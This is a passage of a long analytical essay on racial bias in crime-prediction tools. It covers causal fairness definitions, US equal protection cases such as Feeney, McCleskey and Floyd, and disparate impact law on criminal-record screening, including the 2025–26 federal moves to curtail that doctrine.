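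Cofone and Khern-am-nuai mainly argue that fairness constraints need not make forecasts of crime less accurate, because the usual measure of accuracy treats arrests as the truth. This reasoning is logically sound. In the version of the town where 20% of residents offend in both districts, equal scores would predict arrests less accurately but crime more accurately. In the version where 40% of East's residents and 10% of West's offend, equal scores would predict both less accurately. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai accept that a constraint could overcorrect, so their argument depends on how biased the arrests are. Based on the survey evidence, it is more convincing for drug arrests than for arrests for serious violence.

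Their test also shows how much a constraint can change a model's errors. Their definition of a false positive varies between sections, but the tables make sense if it means someone rated low risk who was rearrested. On that reading, the unconstrained model missed 107 of 262 rearrests of Black people and 124 of 179 rearrests of others. With equal selection rates, it missed 250 and 171 because it rated almost everyone low risk. It also wrongly rated only 2 Black people high risk, down from 63. Requiring equal error rates had a milder effect, with 133 and 128 missed rearrests.

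The first constraint would have no downside only if nearly all of the additional missed arrests were false or for offences that the court does not care about. Many may well have been too minor to matter to the court, since the data include misdemeanours and the authors think courts should predict violence. But bias in arrest records usually means that police overlook other people's crimes, not that the people they arrest are innocent. Their other argument is stronger. They cite research suggesting that several equally accurate models nearly always exist, so a developer can often look for a less unequal one before giving up any accuracy.

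### Whether race can be a cause

Lily Hu and the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann object to the first arrow in the diagram. Hu regards some correlates of race as part of race itself. To estimate the effect of race, a researcher imagines changing a person's race while keeping everything that race does not cause the same. But if living in a segregated neighborhood is part of being Black, race does not cause it, and there is no white version of the same person who differs only in race.

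The score a Black man in East would have received if he were white depends on what else we imagine changing. He might have a different name and skin colour but the same address, or his grandparents might have been able to buy a house in West. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that anyone applying counterfactual fairness must first choose which imagined worlds to consider and how to judge which are closest to ours.

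Kusner and colleagues reply that "race" is shorthand for many more specific changes, each of which may be possible on its own even if nobody could make them all at once. In hiring experiments, for example, researchers change the race an employer perceives by changing the name on a job application. This defence works well for discrimination by a single decision-maker but less well for neighbourhood, because researchers can't learn how segregation affected someone's address by changing the name on a file.

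Another reply is to avoid hypothetical changes to race. Kilbertus and colleagues change the proxy instead, asking what a tool would predict if the person had a different address. Jackson and colleagues select comparable people from each group without changing anything about them.

*Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities* (Yu and Elwert, 2024) divides an observed gap into parts by considering a change to one possible cause. Suppose that heavy patrols cover 25% of group A and 75% of group B. Without these patrols, police would arrest 3% of A and 4% of B. For the people they cover, the patrols raise the chance of arrest by 3 percentage points in A and 4 in B. The arrest rates are then 3.75% and 7%, a gap of 3.25 points. Of that gap, 1 point would exist without heavy patrols, 1.5 points arise because the patrols cover more of group B, and 0.75 points arise because they have a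 larger effect on that group. A fourth component, zero in this example, would appear if patrols were more concentrated on the people they affect most in one group than in the other.

This approach avoids Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection, since nobody's race changes, and a police chief could act on the answer. But to estimate the components, researchers must measure everything that affects both patrols and arrests. Police often patrol where they expect more crime, so researchers would again need to know how much people offend.

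### When a causal rule leaves everyone worse off

Even with a correct diagram and well-defined effects, these rules could be bad ones for choosing whom to detain. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) prove that limiting the effect of race on decisions, or requiring causal versions of equal error rates, almost always leads to a policy that is worse than an available alternative by the standards of everyone in a large class of stakeholders. In college admissions, for example, a causally fair policy would produce fewer graduates and a less diverse class than another policy the college could have adopted. One prominent definition would require the college to admit every applicant with the same probability, whatever their qualifications.

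The equivalent for a court would be a lottery. Suppose each group has 100 defendants. Ten in group A and twenty in group B have a 50% risk of offending, and everyone else has a 5% risk. A lottery that detains a fifth of each group would jail 40 people and prevent an average of 4.7 crimes. Jailing only the thirty high-risk defendants would prevent an average of 15 crimes, while detaining the same number of people in group B and half as many in group A.

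The proof does not cover everything a person might value. Someone who cares most about equal detention rates might still choose the lottery, and so might someone who thinks it wrong, whatever the results, to detain people for traits that an unjust society gave them. Nilforoshan and colleagues also judge policies by their effects on real outcomes, so their argument, like the one for a single threshold, is weaker when a court has only arrest records.

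## American constitutional law and the test of intent

The Fourteenth Amendment to the American Constitution forbids states to deny anyone "the equal protection of the laws". A judge applying it to a crime tool first asks whether the government used race openly, not how much of a racial gap comes from policing. If the government did use race openly, it faces strict scrutiny. It must show that it needed to use race to achieve a compelling aim, and it usually loses. If the rule is facially neutral, the government normally has to show only that the rule is a rational way to pursue a legitimate aim, and it usually wins. A neutral rule faces strict scrutiny only if a challenger proves that officials adopted it for a racial purpose.

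### Accurate generalisations

A tool that added points for being Black would face strict scrutiny even if Black people did commit more of the crime it predicts. Starr (2023), in *Statistical Discrimination*, shows that the Supreme Court has repeatedly refused to let governments use statistics about groups, even correct ones, to justify discrimination by race or sex.

Most of these cases concern sex. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), Oklahoma defended a law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state cited figures showing that police had arrested about 2% of men aged 18 to 20 for drink-driving, compared with 0.18% of women. The Court struck the law down because it burdened the great majority of young men for what a few had done. The justices also doubted the figures, suggesting that police might arrest a drunk young man but escort a drunk young woman home. Starr thinks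 the ban on such generalizations must be at least as firm for race, since racial classifications face strict scrutiny and those based on sex face a milder test.

*Buck v. Davis* (2017) comes closer to crime prediction. A Texas jury could sentence Duane Buck to death only if it found that he was likely to be violent again. A psychologist called by Buck's own lawyer testified that being Black made this more likely. The case formally concerned the lawyer's incompetence, but Chief Justice Roberts also rejected the psychologist's reasoning, writing that "our law punishes people for what they do, not who they are".

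The ban has limits. Courts generally let police look for a suspect of the race a witness described, because the description is evidence about one person. Governments can also generalise about traits that courts do not specially protect, such as age. But Starr points to a separate line of criminal cases in which the Court refused to let states treat poor or unemployed defendants worse because they supposedly pose a higher risk of crime. She concludes that many American risk tools break this rule by counting social disadvantage against people, though lawyers have rarely challenged them. If she is right, the Dutch minister's defence that a neighbourhood score selects on socio-economic status and not on race could create a new problem in an American criminal court.

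The ban also makes it harder to correct biased records. Mayson's proposal to give a Black man's past arrests less weight than a white man's would use race explicitly, even though it is meant to remove a distortion.

### "Because of" and "in spite of"

The modern test for neutral rules comes from *Washington v. Davis* (1976). Black applicants to the police force in Washington, D.C., challenged a verbal test that they failed about four times as often as white applicants. The Court held that a racial disparity alone does not make a neutral rule unconstitutional. It feared that ruling otherwise would put many taxes, welfare schemes and licensing laws at risk, because they burden poorer people more.

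A year later, the Court explained how a challenger can prove a hidden purpose. Arlington Heights, a Chicago suburb where 27 of the 64,000 residents were Black, had refused to rezone land for racially integrated low- and moderate-income housing. The Montgomery County Board of Education's *Brief in Opposition* (2026), a filing in a current school case, lists the kinds of evidence the Court considered relevant, including the history of the decision, the events leading up to it, departures from normal procedure, officials' statements and the size of the racial effect. A challenger need only prove that race was one motivating factor, but the government can still win by showing that it would have made the same decision anyway. The suburb's challengers failed to prove that race was a motivating factor.

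In *Feeney* (1979), the Court decided that knowing about an effect is not the same as intending it. Massachusetts gave veterans priority for government jobs, and over 98% of its veterans were men. Legislators knew the rule would exclude women, but the Court upheld it because the challenger had not shown that they acted at least partly "because of" the harm to women, and not merely "in spite of" it.

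By this standard, a police force can buy a tool knowing that its neighbourhood item will raise Black people's scores, as long as its purpose is to improve forecasts. It makes no difference whether East has more crime or only more patrols. Courts can therefore decide most constitutional cases without working out where the correlation comes from.

### Statistics about other people's cases

A Georgia jury sentenced Warren McCleskey, a Black man, to death for killing a white police officer. He tried to prove discrimination with statistics from a study by David Baldus and colleagues of more than 2,000 murder cases in the state. Defendants received a death sentence in 11% of cases with a white victim and 1% of cases with a Black victim. After the researchers controlled for 39 other factors, the odds of a death sentence were still 4.3 times as high when the victim was white.

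In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court assumed the study was sound but ruled 5–4 against McCleskey. The study showed a pattern across many prosecutors and juries, but did not prove that anyone in McCleskey's own case had acted because of race. The majority added that criminal justice depends on discretion, so the Court would require exceptionally clear proof before inferring that someone had abused it.

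Part of this reasoning doesn't fit a risk assessment tool, because each Georgia jury was different, whereas a tool applies one formula to everyone. An auditor with access to the formula can calculate how many points a defendant's address added to his score, but can't tell from that calculation why anyone included the address in the formula.

### *Floyd* and the choice of benchmark

In *Floyd v. City of New York* (2013), a challenge to the police practice of stopping people on the street, Judge Shira Scheindlin of the federal trial court in Manhattan looked closely at whether crime explained the racial disparity in stops. She heard evidence about 4.4 million stops between January 2004 and June 2012. Of the people stopped, 52% were Black, 31% Hispanic and 10% white. The city's population in 2010 was roughly 23% Black, 29% Hispanic and 33% white. Officers arrested 6% of the people they stopped,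 gave another 6% a summons and let the other 88% go.

Comparing the racial makeup of the people stopped with that of the city's population proves little, because police send more officers to places with more crime. Each side therefore proposed a benchmark, an estimate of whom officers would have stopped if race had not influenced them.

Jeffrey Fagan, the plaintiffs' expert, used regression to predict the number of stops in each area from its racial mix, controlling for reported crime, police deployment and social conditions. Areas with more Black and Hispanic residents had more stops than their crime rates would predict. Within areas, too, police were more likely to stop Black and Hispanic people than white people. In the data for 2004 to 2009, officers were about 14% more likely to use force on Black people they stopped than on comparable white people. The odds of a stop leading to an arrest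 or summons were 8% lower for Black people. This suggested that officers had stopped them on weaker grounds, although outcome tests of this kind can mislead.

The city's experts, Dennis Smith and Robert Purtell, compared the race of people stopped with the race of known crime suspects. Black and Hispanic people made up 87% of those stopped in 2011 and 2012. They also made up about 83% of known suspects and 90% of suspects in violent crimes. Measured against this benchmark, the stops showed little or no racial disparity.

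The city had a serious argument, because victims' descriptions are among the best evidence of who commits violent crime. A population count includes small children and people who stay home all evening, and nobody expects police to stop them as often as people near the scene of several robberies. A 2007 RAND study for the New York police had found that the result depended heavily on the benchmark. Officers stopped Black pedestrians about 50% more often than their share of the population would predict, but 20% to 30% less often than their share of suspect descriptions would predict. The city could also argue that officers need only reasonable suspicion to stop someone, so many lawful stops will find nothing. Smith questioned whether all the people released were innocent, since a stop may prevent a crime.

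Scheindlin accepted that the suspect benchmark might be valid if the people stopped were criminals or matched a suspect's description. But police had released nearly nine in ten of them without a summons or arrest, and recorded a match with a specific description in only 13% of stops. She saw no reason to assume that innocent people had the same racial mix as criminals.

In a hypothetical precinct, 5,000 residents belong to group A and 5,000 to group B. Two hundred people offend, 40 from group A and 160 from group B. Police stop 1,000 different people, including 24 offenders from group A and 96 offenders from group B. The other 880 are innocent.

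| | Innocent people stopped in A | Innocent people stopped in B | Group B's share of all stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken stops fall evenly on innocent residents | 445 (9.0% of them) | 435 (9.0% of them) | 53% |
| All stops match the race of offenders | 176 (3.5% of them) | 704 (14.5% of them) | 80% |

The stops in the second row are fair by the city's benchmark, because group B accounts for 80% of both offenders and stops. But police stop innocent members of group B at about four times the rate of innocent members of group A.

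The example supports Scheindlin's objection, but it doesn't show that the first row is the right standard. Innocent members of group B might spend more time outdoors at night near places where robberies happen. Police could then stop more of them without considering race. Fagan's controls for crime accounted for differences between areas, but not for who was outdoors within an area. Scheindlin found no evidence that innocent Black people behaved more suspiciously, and thought that assuming so was racially biased. This was a reasonable way to decide the case on the evidence she had, though a direct count of people on the street would have tested the point better.

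Besides the statistics, the evidence of intent included an officer's secret recording of a commander telling him to stop "the right people" and mentioning "male blacks 14 to 20, 21". Scheindlin found that the city had a policy of "indirect racial profiling", which directed stops at racial groups because they appeared often in local suspect data. She held that police may look for a particular suspect of a described race, but may not treat everyone of that race as more suspicious because some of them commit crimes, even if the suspect data are accurate.

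Her ruling does not prevent police from sending more officers to places with more crime. Under Fagan's benchmark, which she preferred, a high local crime rate is a legitimate reason for more stops. The ruling also does not bind other courts. An appeals court suspended her orders and removed her from the case, saying that she had compromised the appearance of impartiality. A new mayor then dropped the city's appeal, so no higher court decided which benchmark was right.

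### A model has no purpose

A court could examine New York commanders' reasons for their choices, but a learned model has no reasons of its own. If its designer wanted accurate forecasts and the police wanted a useful tool, nobody has acted "because of" race in the sense used in *Feeney*.

A challenger can still look for a racial purpose among the people involved, such as the designer who chose the inputs or the official who set the threshold for a high score. The kinds of evidence listed in *Arlington Heights* could help. For example, a judge might doubt an agency's stated reasons for adopting a tool if it skipped its usual tests first. Evidence that the agency merely knew about the racial effect would be weaker.

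One could argue that the intent test permits too much automated discrimination. If an official kept a variable because it revealed race and race predicted arrest, the official would have a racial purpose. An algorithm can keep the same variable because of the same correlations, and the lack of intent doesn't make the people it scores any better off. Starr accepts that existing doctrine is "poorly equipped to handle" neutral algorithms with unequal effects. But if the law didn't require some intent, almost any tool would be suspect, since nearly every useful predictor correlates with race.

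### Neutral criteria with a racial aim

In *Students for Fair Admissions* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that Harvard and the University of North Carolina could not consider applicants' race in admissions. The majority said that a university may consider an applicant's essay about how race affected his or her life, but may not use essays to bring back the forbidden system, because "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly". The Court didn't decide whether a school may adopt a neutral criterion, such as family income, to change its racial mix.

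This question matters for crime tools because a designer may aim either to help or to harm a racial group. A designer who includes neighbourhood in order to raise Black people's scores clearly has a racial purpose, and one who removes it in order to lower those scores may have one too. The removal would be easier to defend with evidence that arrests in some neighbourhoods overstate crime, because removing the variable could then improve the forecast for everyone.

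ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026) reports that the Court agreed on 19 October 2026 to hear a case about what challengers to such criteria must prove. The case, *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education*, was still undecided in early December. A group of mainly Asian American parents is challenging admissions to four selective middle schools in Maryland. Pupils enter a lottery if they score in the top 15% among pupils at schools with similar levels of poverty. According to Association for Education Fairness' *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026), pupils from the richest schools, where Asian American pupils are concentrated, needed a maths score at the 93rd percentile for the whole district, while those from the poorest schools needed only the 60th.

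The lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American pupils' share of places was still larger than their share of applicants. According to Somin (2026), in *Supreme Court Will Hear Case on "Facially Neutral" Discrimination Against Asian Students*, the question before the justices is whether a challenger must show that the group as a whole did worse than its share of the applicant pool. Some appeals courts require harm to the whole group, while others accept harm to an individual (Bloomberg Law, *US Law Week Feb. 2026 Circuit Split Review*, 2026). Somin, whose wife represented the parents in a similar Virginia case, thinks that requiring harm to the whole group would permit a great deal of deliberate discrimination.

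The Montgomery County Board of Education says it adopted the lottery because the pandemic prevented an in-person exam. The parents rely heavily on statements about racial balance that predate an earlier admissions scheme, which different officials introduced. The board also points out that the trial judge separately found no plausible sign of racial intent in the lottery, so the parents could still lose their case even if they win in the Supreme Court.

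The outcome could affect disputes like *Floyd*. In 2013 New York's police commissioner, Raymond Kelly, argued that Black people were stopped too rarely, because they made up 53% of people stopped but about 70% to 75% of those described as violent offenders. If a court required harm to the group as a whole and accepted this benchmark, officers who had deliberately stopped people because they were Black could escape liability on the ground that Black people's share of stops was below the benchmark. The appeals court that covers New York rejected this kind of defence in 2024, holding that a racially motivated policy is subject to strict scrutiny even if it fails to achieve its aim. But even if the Supreme Court agrees, challengers will still have to prove a racial motive.

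### Proving purpose after *Allen v. Milligan*

The Supreme Court's *Allen v. Milligan* (2026) suggests that such proof may be hard to obtain. Federal judges had ordered Alabama to create a second congressional district in which Black voters could elect their preferred candidate. The legislature passed a new map that still had only one. After an 11-day trial with 51 witnesses, three judges concluded that the state had discriminated deliberately, and they reaffirmed this in May 2026. On 2 June, the Supreme Court let Alabama use the map while the case continued. The majority said the judges had failed to presume that the legislature acted in good faith and had instead treated its legal disagreement with their earlier order as proof of racial animus.

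Justice Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, replied that race need only have been one motivating factor and that the Court should accept a trial court's plausible findings of fact. She cited the state's sharp departures from its usual rules for drawing districts, a kind of evidence that judges should consider under *Arlington Heights*.

The order is temporary, and the majority decided only that Alabama was likely to win. The case also involved a legislature and an imminent election, so the reasoning may not extend to a police force buying software. But an agency that kept using a neighbourhood score after a court criticised the score's racial effect could similarly argue that it disagreed with the criticism and had no racial aim.

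The Supreme Court also faulted the judges for not following *Louisiana v. Callais*, an April 2026 decision on the Voting Rights Act. Under that decision, challengers who say that people vote along racial lines must show that party loyalty does not explain the pattern. In a 2024 case about South Carolina, the Court had likewise required people challenging a map under the Constitution to separate race from politics. Race and party are closely correlated in both states, so whoever must separate them is at a disadvantage. If judges applied the same approach to crime tools, a defendant would have to show that differences in offending do not explain a score's racial pattern, which arrest records alone cannot show.

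### California's alternative

California has departed from *McCleskey* in its own courts. Under its Racial Justice Act of 2020, a defendant can challenge a charge, conviction or sentence without proving that anyone meant to discriminate. For example, a defendant can show that they received a longer sentence than people in a similar position, and that courts in the same county more often impose longer sentences for that offence on people of the defendant's race. A defendant can also compare sentences by the race of the victim, as Baldus did. Baldus's figures covered a whole state, but the Act requires county evidence. The defendant must show that a violation is more likely than not, and prosecutors can respond with race-neutral reasons for the disparity.

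In 2022 the legislature extended the Act to older cases and required judges to consider whether racially biased policing helped produce the differences in the data. If prosecutors justify a severe sentence by citing past convictions, the judge must consider any defence evidence that racial profiling may have contributed to those convictions. A reason counts as race-neutral only if systemic racial bias has not influenced it.

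Under these rules, the source of a correlation matters in a way it usually does not under the federal test of intent. The Act applies to charges, convictions and sentences, not to risk scores as such. A similar rule for scores would let a defendant from East argue that three arrests there mean less than three in West.

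## American disparate impact law and the defence of necessity

In employment and housing, Congress has gone further than the Constitution requires. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Fair Housing Act of 1968, an employer or landlord can be liable for a neutral rule that burdens one racial group more than others, even if nobody intended it to. Neither statute covers a judge's bail decision or a police patrol. But employers and landlords also try to predict crime, usually from criminal records, and judges have reviewed those predictions since the 1970s.

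### *Griggs* and the three steps

The doctrine began with *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power, a North Carolina electricity company, had long confined Black workers to its lowest-paid department. On the day Title VII took effect in 1965, it began requiring new employees in its better departments to pass two general aptitude tests as well as hold a high school diploma. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. White employees hired before the requirements had done their jobs well without meeting them. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Duke Power because the company had not shown that either requirement was related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the justices held that the requirements were unlawful even without it.

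The justices mentioned that segregated schools had given Black pupils an inferior education, but their ruling did not depend on it. The company could defend its diploma requirement only if a diploma predicted job performance, whatever the cause of the gap, even if segregation explained all of it.

Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that would narrow the doctrine sharply, sets out the steps of a case. The person suing must show that a particular practice causes an unequal effect by race. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Even if the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective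 alternative with a smaller racial effect. Neither side has to explain why a variable the employer uses correlates with race.

### How unequal, and who caused it

In 1978 federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which include a rule of thumb for identifying an unequal effect. The agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of an unequal effect if it is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for jobs at a warehouse that is considering two rules on criminal records.

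| Rule | Group A applicants who pass | Group B applicants who pass | B's pass rate as a share of A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject anyone with an arrest or conviction | 900 (90%) | 700 (70%) | 78% |
| Reject only recent convictions for theft or violence | 950 (95%) | 850 (85%) | 89% |

Both rules reject members of group B three times as often as members of group A, but only the broader rule has a pass-rate ratio below four-fifths. The test compares pass rates, so it tends to miss disparities in rules that most applicants satisfy. It also ignores sample size. If ten people from each group applied, and nine from group A and seven from group B passed, the ratio would still be 78%, but chance could easily explain the difference. Courts therefore also consider statistical significance and do not treat the four-fifths rule as decisive.

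The claimant also has to prove causation. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), a Dallas group complained that Texas officials had reinforced segregation by granting too many tax credits for low-income housing in mainly Black areas and too few in white suburbs. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. But it told judges to impose a "robust causality" requirement, under which the claimant must identify a policy that caused the racial imbalance. The majority feared that defendants would adopt racial quotas if they could be liable for disparities they had not created. Back in the trial court, the group lost because it had not identified such a policy.

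Appeals courts have since disagreed about what a policy must cause for a disparate impact claim to proceed. A Virginia trailer park required adult residents to prove they were in the country legally, and in 2018 a federal appeals court let Latino families challenge the rule because it was far more likely to exclude Latinos. In 2019 another appeals court rejected a claim against Dallas landlords who refused tenants with housing vouchers. Most voucher holders there were Black, but the court reasoned that the landlords' policy had not caused that disparity.

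On the stricter view, a landlord who bans people with criminal records could answer that landlords did not create the racial gap in those records. That answer would work equally well whether the gap came from biased policing or from a difference in offending. On the looser view, the claim could go forward in either case. The causation requirement therefore does not separate distortion from a real difference, even though it seems to concern where a correlation comes from.

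### The criminal record in court

Buck Green, a Black man who had been imprisoned for refusing military service, applied in 1970 to be a clerk at the Missouri Pacific Railroad's headquarters in St Louis. The railroad rejected him because it refused everyone with a conviction for anything more serious than a minor traffic offence. According to its own applications, the policy excluded about 53 of every 1,000 Black applicants and 22 of every 1,000 white applicants. The policy would have passed the four-fifths test, since the Black pass rate was 97% of the white one, but the appeals court compared rejection rates instead and found an unequal effect.

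The railroad cited cargo theft, the handling of company money, liability for violent employees and the disruption when an employee reoffends. In 1975 the court accepted that such concerns could matter in individual decisions, but held that they could not justify a permanent ban covering every offence and every job. It later approved an order that let the railroad consider a record if the railroad also considered how serious the offence was, how long ago it occurred and what the job involved. Lawyers still call these the *Green* factors. The judges did not ask whether Black applicants had more convictions because they had committed more crimes or because police and prosecutors had treated them differently.

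*El v. SEPTA* (2007) examined the evidence about risk more closely. Douglas El drove disabled passengers for a contractor of SEPTA, Philadelphia's transport authority. The contractor dismissed him after learning that he had been convicted of murder over a gang fight about forty years earlier, when he was 15. SEPTA did not allow anyone ever convicted of a violent crime to do this work. The appeals court said that an employer cannot rely on common sense alone, and that a policy must accurately distinguish applicants who pose an unacceptable risk from those who do not.

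El lost despite the demanding standard the court had set. SEPTA's experts, including Alfred Blumstein, supported its claims that people with old violent convictions remained a greater risk than people with none, and that its passengers were especially vulnerable. El called no expert in reply. The judges had doubts about SEPTA's evidence, and said that a jury might have had to decide the case if El had produced evidence that former offenders eventually become no riskier than anyone else.

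Two years later Blumstein and Kiminori Nakamura published evidence of the kind El had lacked. They followed people arrested for the first time in New York State in 1980 and estimated when their risk of another arrest fell to that of the general population of the same age. For someone first arrested for robbery at 18, this took 7.7 years. The finding weakens the case for lifetime bans, but it concerns new arrests, not new crimes, so the problem with labels remains.

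The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, drew on these cases in its 2012 guidance for employers. It cited national racial differences in arrest and imprisonment to support the view that excluding people with criminal records has an unequal racial effect. An employer could defend an exclusion by showing statistically that it predicted conduct at work, or by applying the *Green* factors and then usually giving each rejected applicant a chance to explain. The commission also distinguished arrests from convictions. Because an arrest does not prove that someone committed a crime, employers were not to reject people for an arrest alone, but they could consider the conduct behind it if that conduct made the person unfit for the job. This distinction addresses possible distortion in arrest records without requiring anyone to measure it.

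Judges were less willing than the commission to rely on national figures. In 2013 a judge threw out the commission's case against Freeman, a company that checked applicants' criminal and credit histories, calling it "a theory in search of facts to support it". An appeals court upheld the result because the commission's expert had made too many errors. In 2020 another appeals court dismissed a claim by two Black applicants whom the technology company NTT Data had turned away because of their convictions. The court held that national conviction rates did not show that the company's policy had an unequal effect among people qualified for its jobs. If qualified applicants of both races rarely have records, the national gap may largely disappear among them. But the employer usually holds the figures needed to check this, which makes it hard for a claimant to start a case.

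### CoreLogic's screening tool

Landlords increasingly buy such predictions from specialist companies. Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail, who had been severely disabled in an accident, to leave a nursing home and move into her flat in Connecticut. In 2016 the building's manager refused to allow it. CrimSAFE, a screening product sold by CoreLogic, had reported a disqualifying criminal record but did not show the staff handling the application what the record was. The record was a 2014 shoplifting charge that prosecutors later dropped.

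Arroyo and a fair-housing organisation sued CoreLogic. In 2019 the judge let the disparate impact claim proceed, which suggested that a company selling a screening tool might be liable for the tool's effects. After a trial, she ruled in July 2023 that the Fair Housing Act did not apply to CoreLogic, because the building's manager had chosen the disqualifying categories and made the decision. The plaintiffs appealed. Her ruling depended mainly on who had made the decision, so it gives landlords little guidance on how well a dropped shoplifting charge predicts a tenant's behaviour.

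If other courts follow the ruling, it could mean that neither the vendor nor the landlord is held responsible. The vendor can say that it only matched records, and the landlord may know little about how the matching works. In 2024, a judge in California took a different view of hiring software and allowed an applicant to sue the vendor Workday on the theory that it had acted as an agent of the employers who used its product.

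CoreLogic's screening business, since renamed SafeRent, faced another suit in Massachusetts over a score based partly on credit history. The claimants said the score underrated Black and Hispanic tenants who had housing vouchers because it ignored how much of the rent a voucher would pay. In 2024 SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million and agreed not to give landlords such scores for voucher holders for five years. The settlement sets no precedent, but the claimants pointed to something the score left out, and the necessity step can expose that kind of defect.

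### Does every model that predicts pass?

*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, argues that an employer can almost always show that a data-mining model predicts something relevant to the job, because data mining looks for variables that predict an outcome. If judges accept prediction as proof of necessity, a model will meet that standard even when its predictions rely on race.

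One answer is to ask what an address predicts. Suppose the warehouse rejects East residents because it needs to prevent theft. In the town where people in both districts offend at the same rate but police arrest more of them in East, an address predicts arrests but not theft, so the defence should fail. In the town where East residents offend twice as often, an address does predict crime, and the employer has at least part of a defence. A judge who insisted on evidence about crimes could therefore reach different results in the two towns without asking what caused the racial gap, while a judge who accepted arrest data would reach the same result in both.

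This test would not catch every proxy. An address that predicts theft only through its correlation with race is a proxy on Prince and Schwarcz's account, but it could still pass the necessity step.

Emily Black, Pauline Kim and their colleagues offer another answer in their research on less discriminatory algorithms. They argue that several equally accurate models usually exist for the same task, and that these models can have different racial effects. Two models that each misjudge 20% of applicants can disagree about up to 40% of them if they misjudge different people. Black and her colleagues infer that a company has no good reason to use the more unequal model, and that the law should expect companies to search for a less discriminatory one before using a model.

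The narrower rule in the warehouse example could be such an alternative. Suppose that 40 of the 2,000 applicants would steal if hired, and that each rule would exclude 16 of them. The narrower rule would prevent as much theft as the broader one while rejecting 200 people instead of 400 and halving the number rejected in each group, so an employer would have trouble justifying the broader rule.

Suppose instead that the narrower rule excluded only 15 of the 40. Mathematics can't settle whether letting 200 more people through justifies one additional theft. Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Barocas conclude in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that no definition can be purely quantitative, and that courts will need a standard of reasonableness. They add that an alternative that looks better on past data may not be better for new applicants.

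Label bias can distort this comparison too. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues showed that dropping neighbourhood from a model can make it worse at predicting arrests but better at predicting crimes. If a claimant proposed such a model as an alternative, it would seem less effective, because its improvements would be counted as mistakes when checked against arrest records. The search for alternatives is therefore a strong reply to the objection when the outcome is measured well, as loan defaults usually are, but a weaker one when the outcome is an arrest.

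### The federal retreat

The federal government is now trying to end most uses of the doctrine. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order directed agencies, including the EEOC, to give such cases low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026).

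In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed the parts of its own Title VI rules that supported disparate impact claims, a change that matters more for crime tools than any in employment law. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers organisations that receive federal money, including many police forces and courts. Private citizens have been unable to bring disparate impact claims under it since a Supreme Court decision in 2001, so those claims depended on federal agencies. Someone who objects to the racial effect of a police force's forecasting software now has little recourse in federal law beyond a constitutional claim, which requires proof of intent.

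On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel told the EEOC that its approach to Title VII was unconstitutional. In the Office's view, disparate impact is lawful only as a way to "smoke out" likely intentional discrimination. It would change each of the three steps:

| Step | Statute | Office of Legal Counsel's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal effect | A particular practice causes it | The claimant must rule out external causes and the employer's other practices |
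| Necessity | The employer must demonstrate it | The practice need only be a rational way to pursue a valid purpose |
| Alternative | The employer refuses to adopt one | The claimant must prove that it works equally well, including on cost |

The opinion lists background checks among the practices that are "presumptively job-related", along with aptitude tests and high school graduation requirements. Under this reading, the Missouri Pacific Railroad might have won, because fear of theft gives a blanket ban at least a plausible connection to the job. In the warehouse example, a single additional theft would defeat the narrower rule.

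The government's main argument is that the doctrine itself causes racial discrimination. Nearly every hiring practice affects some group more than others, so an employer who fears a lawsuit has a reason to adjust decisions until the racial totals look safe. The Office cites *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better and the city feared that Black firefighters would sue. The Supreme Court held that this was unlawful discrimination, because the city had no strong basis for expecting to lose such a suit. The Office also relies on *Louisiana v. Callais* and the Supreme Court's order in *Allen v. Milligan*, both about voting districts.

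Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, rejects this argument in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She argues that the law prohibits only *unjustified* effects and protects workers of every race, so it does not make employers favour anyone. She thinks *Callais* is irrelevant because it concerned deliberately race-based districts, whereas Title VII's employment provisions are race-neutral. She adds that the doctrine gives employers a reason to check whether hiring software works. In 2021, for example, the EEOC obtained a settlement for women whom a trucking company had rejected because of a test, although some had already done the job successfully elsewhere.

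New Haven's decision shows that the incentive the government identifies is real. But under *Ricci*, Title VII already forbids an employer to act on that incentive without strong evidence, and the Court left employers free to design a fair test in advance. The Office's reading of necessity is harder to reconcile with the statute. Congress placed the burden of proof on employers in 1991, after the Supreme Court had moved it to workers, and a presumption in the employer's favour undoes much of that change. The Office can reply that Congress never defined "business necessity" and that the Court promised defendants leeway in *Inclusive Communities*. The Office's account of *Griggs* is also strained, since the Court ruled against Duke Power despite a finding that the company had no discriminatory intent. The Office answers that the finding was doubtful because the company introduced its tests on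 the day the Act took effect.

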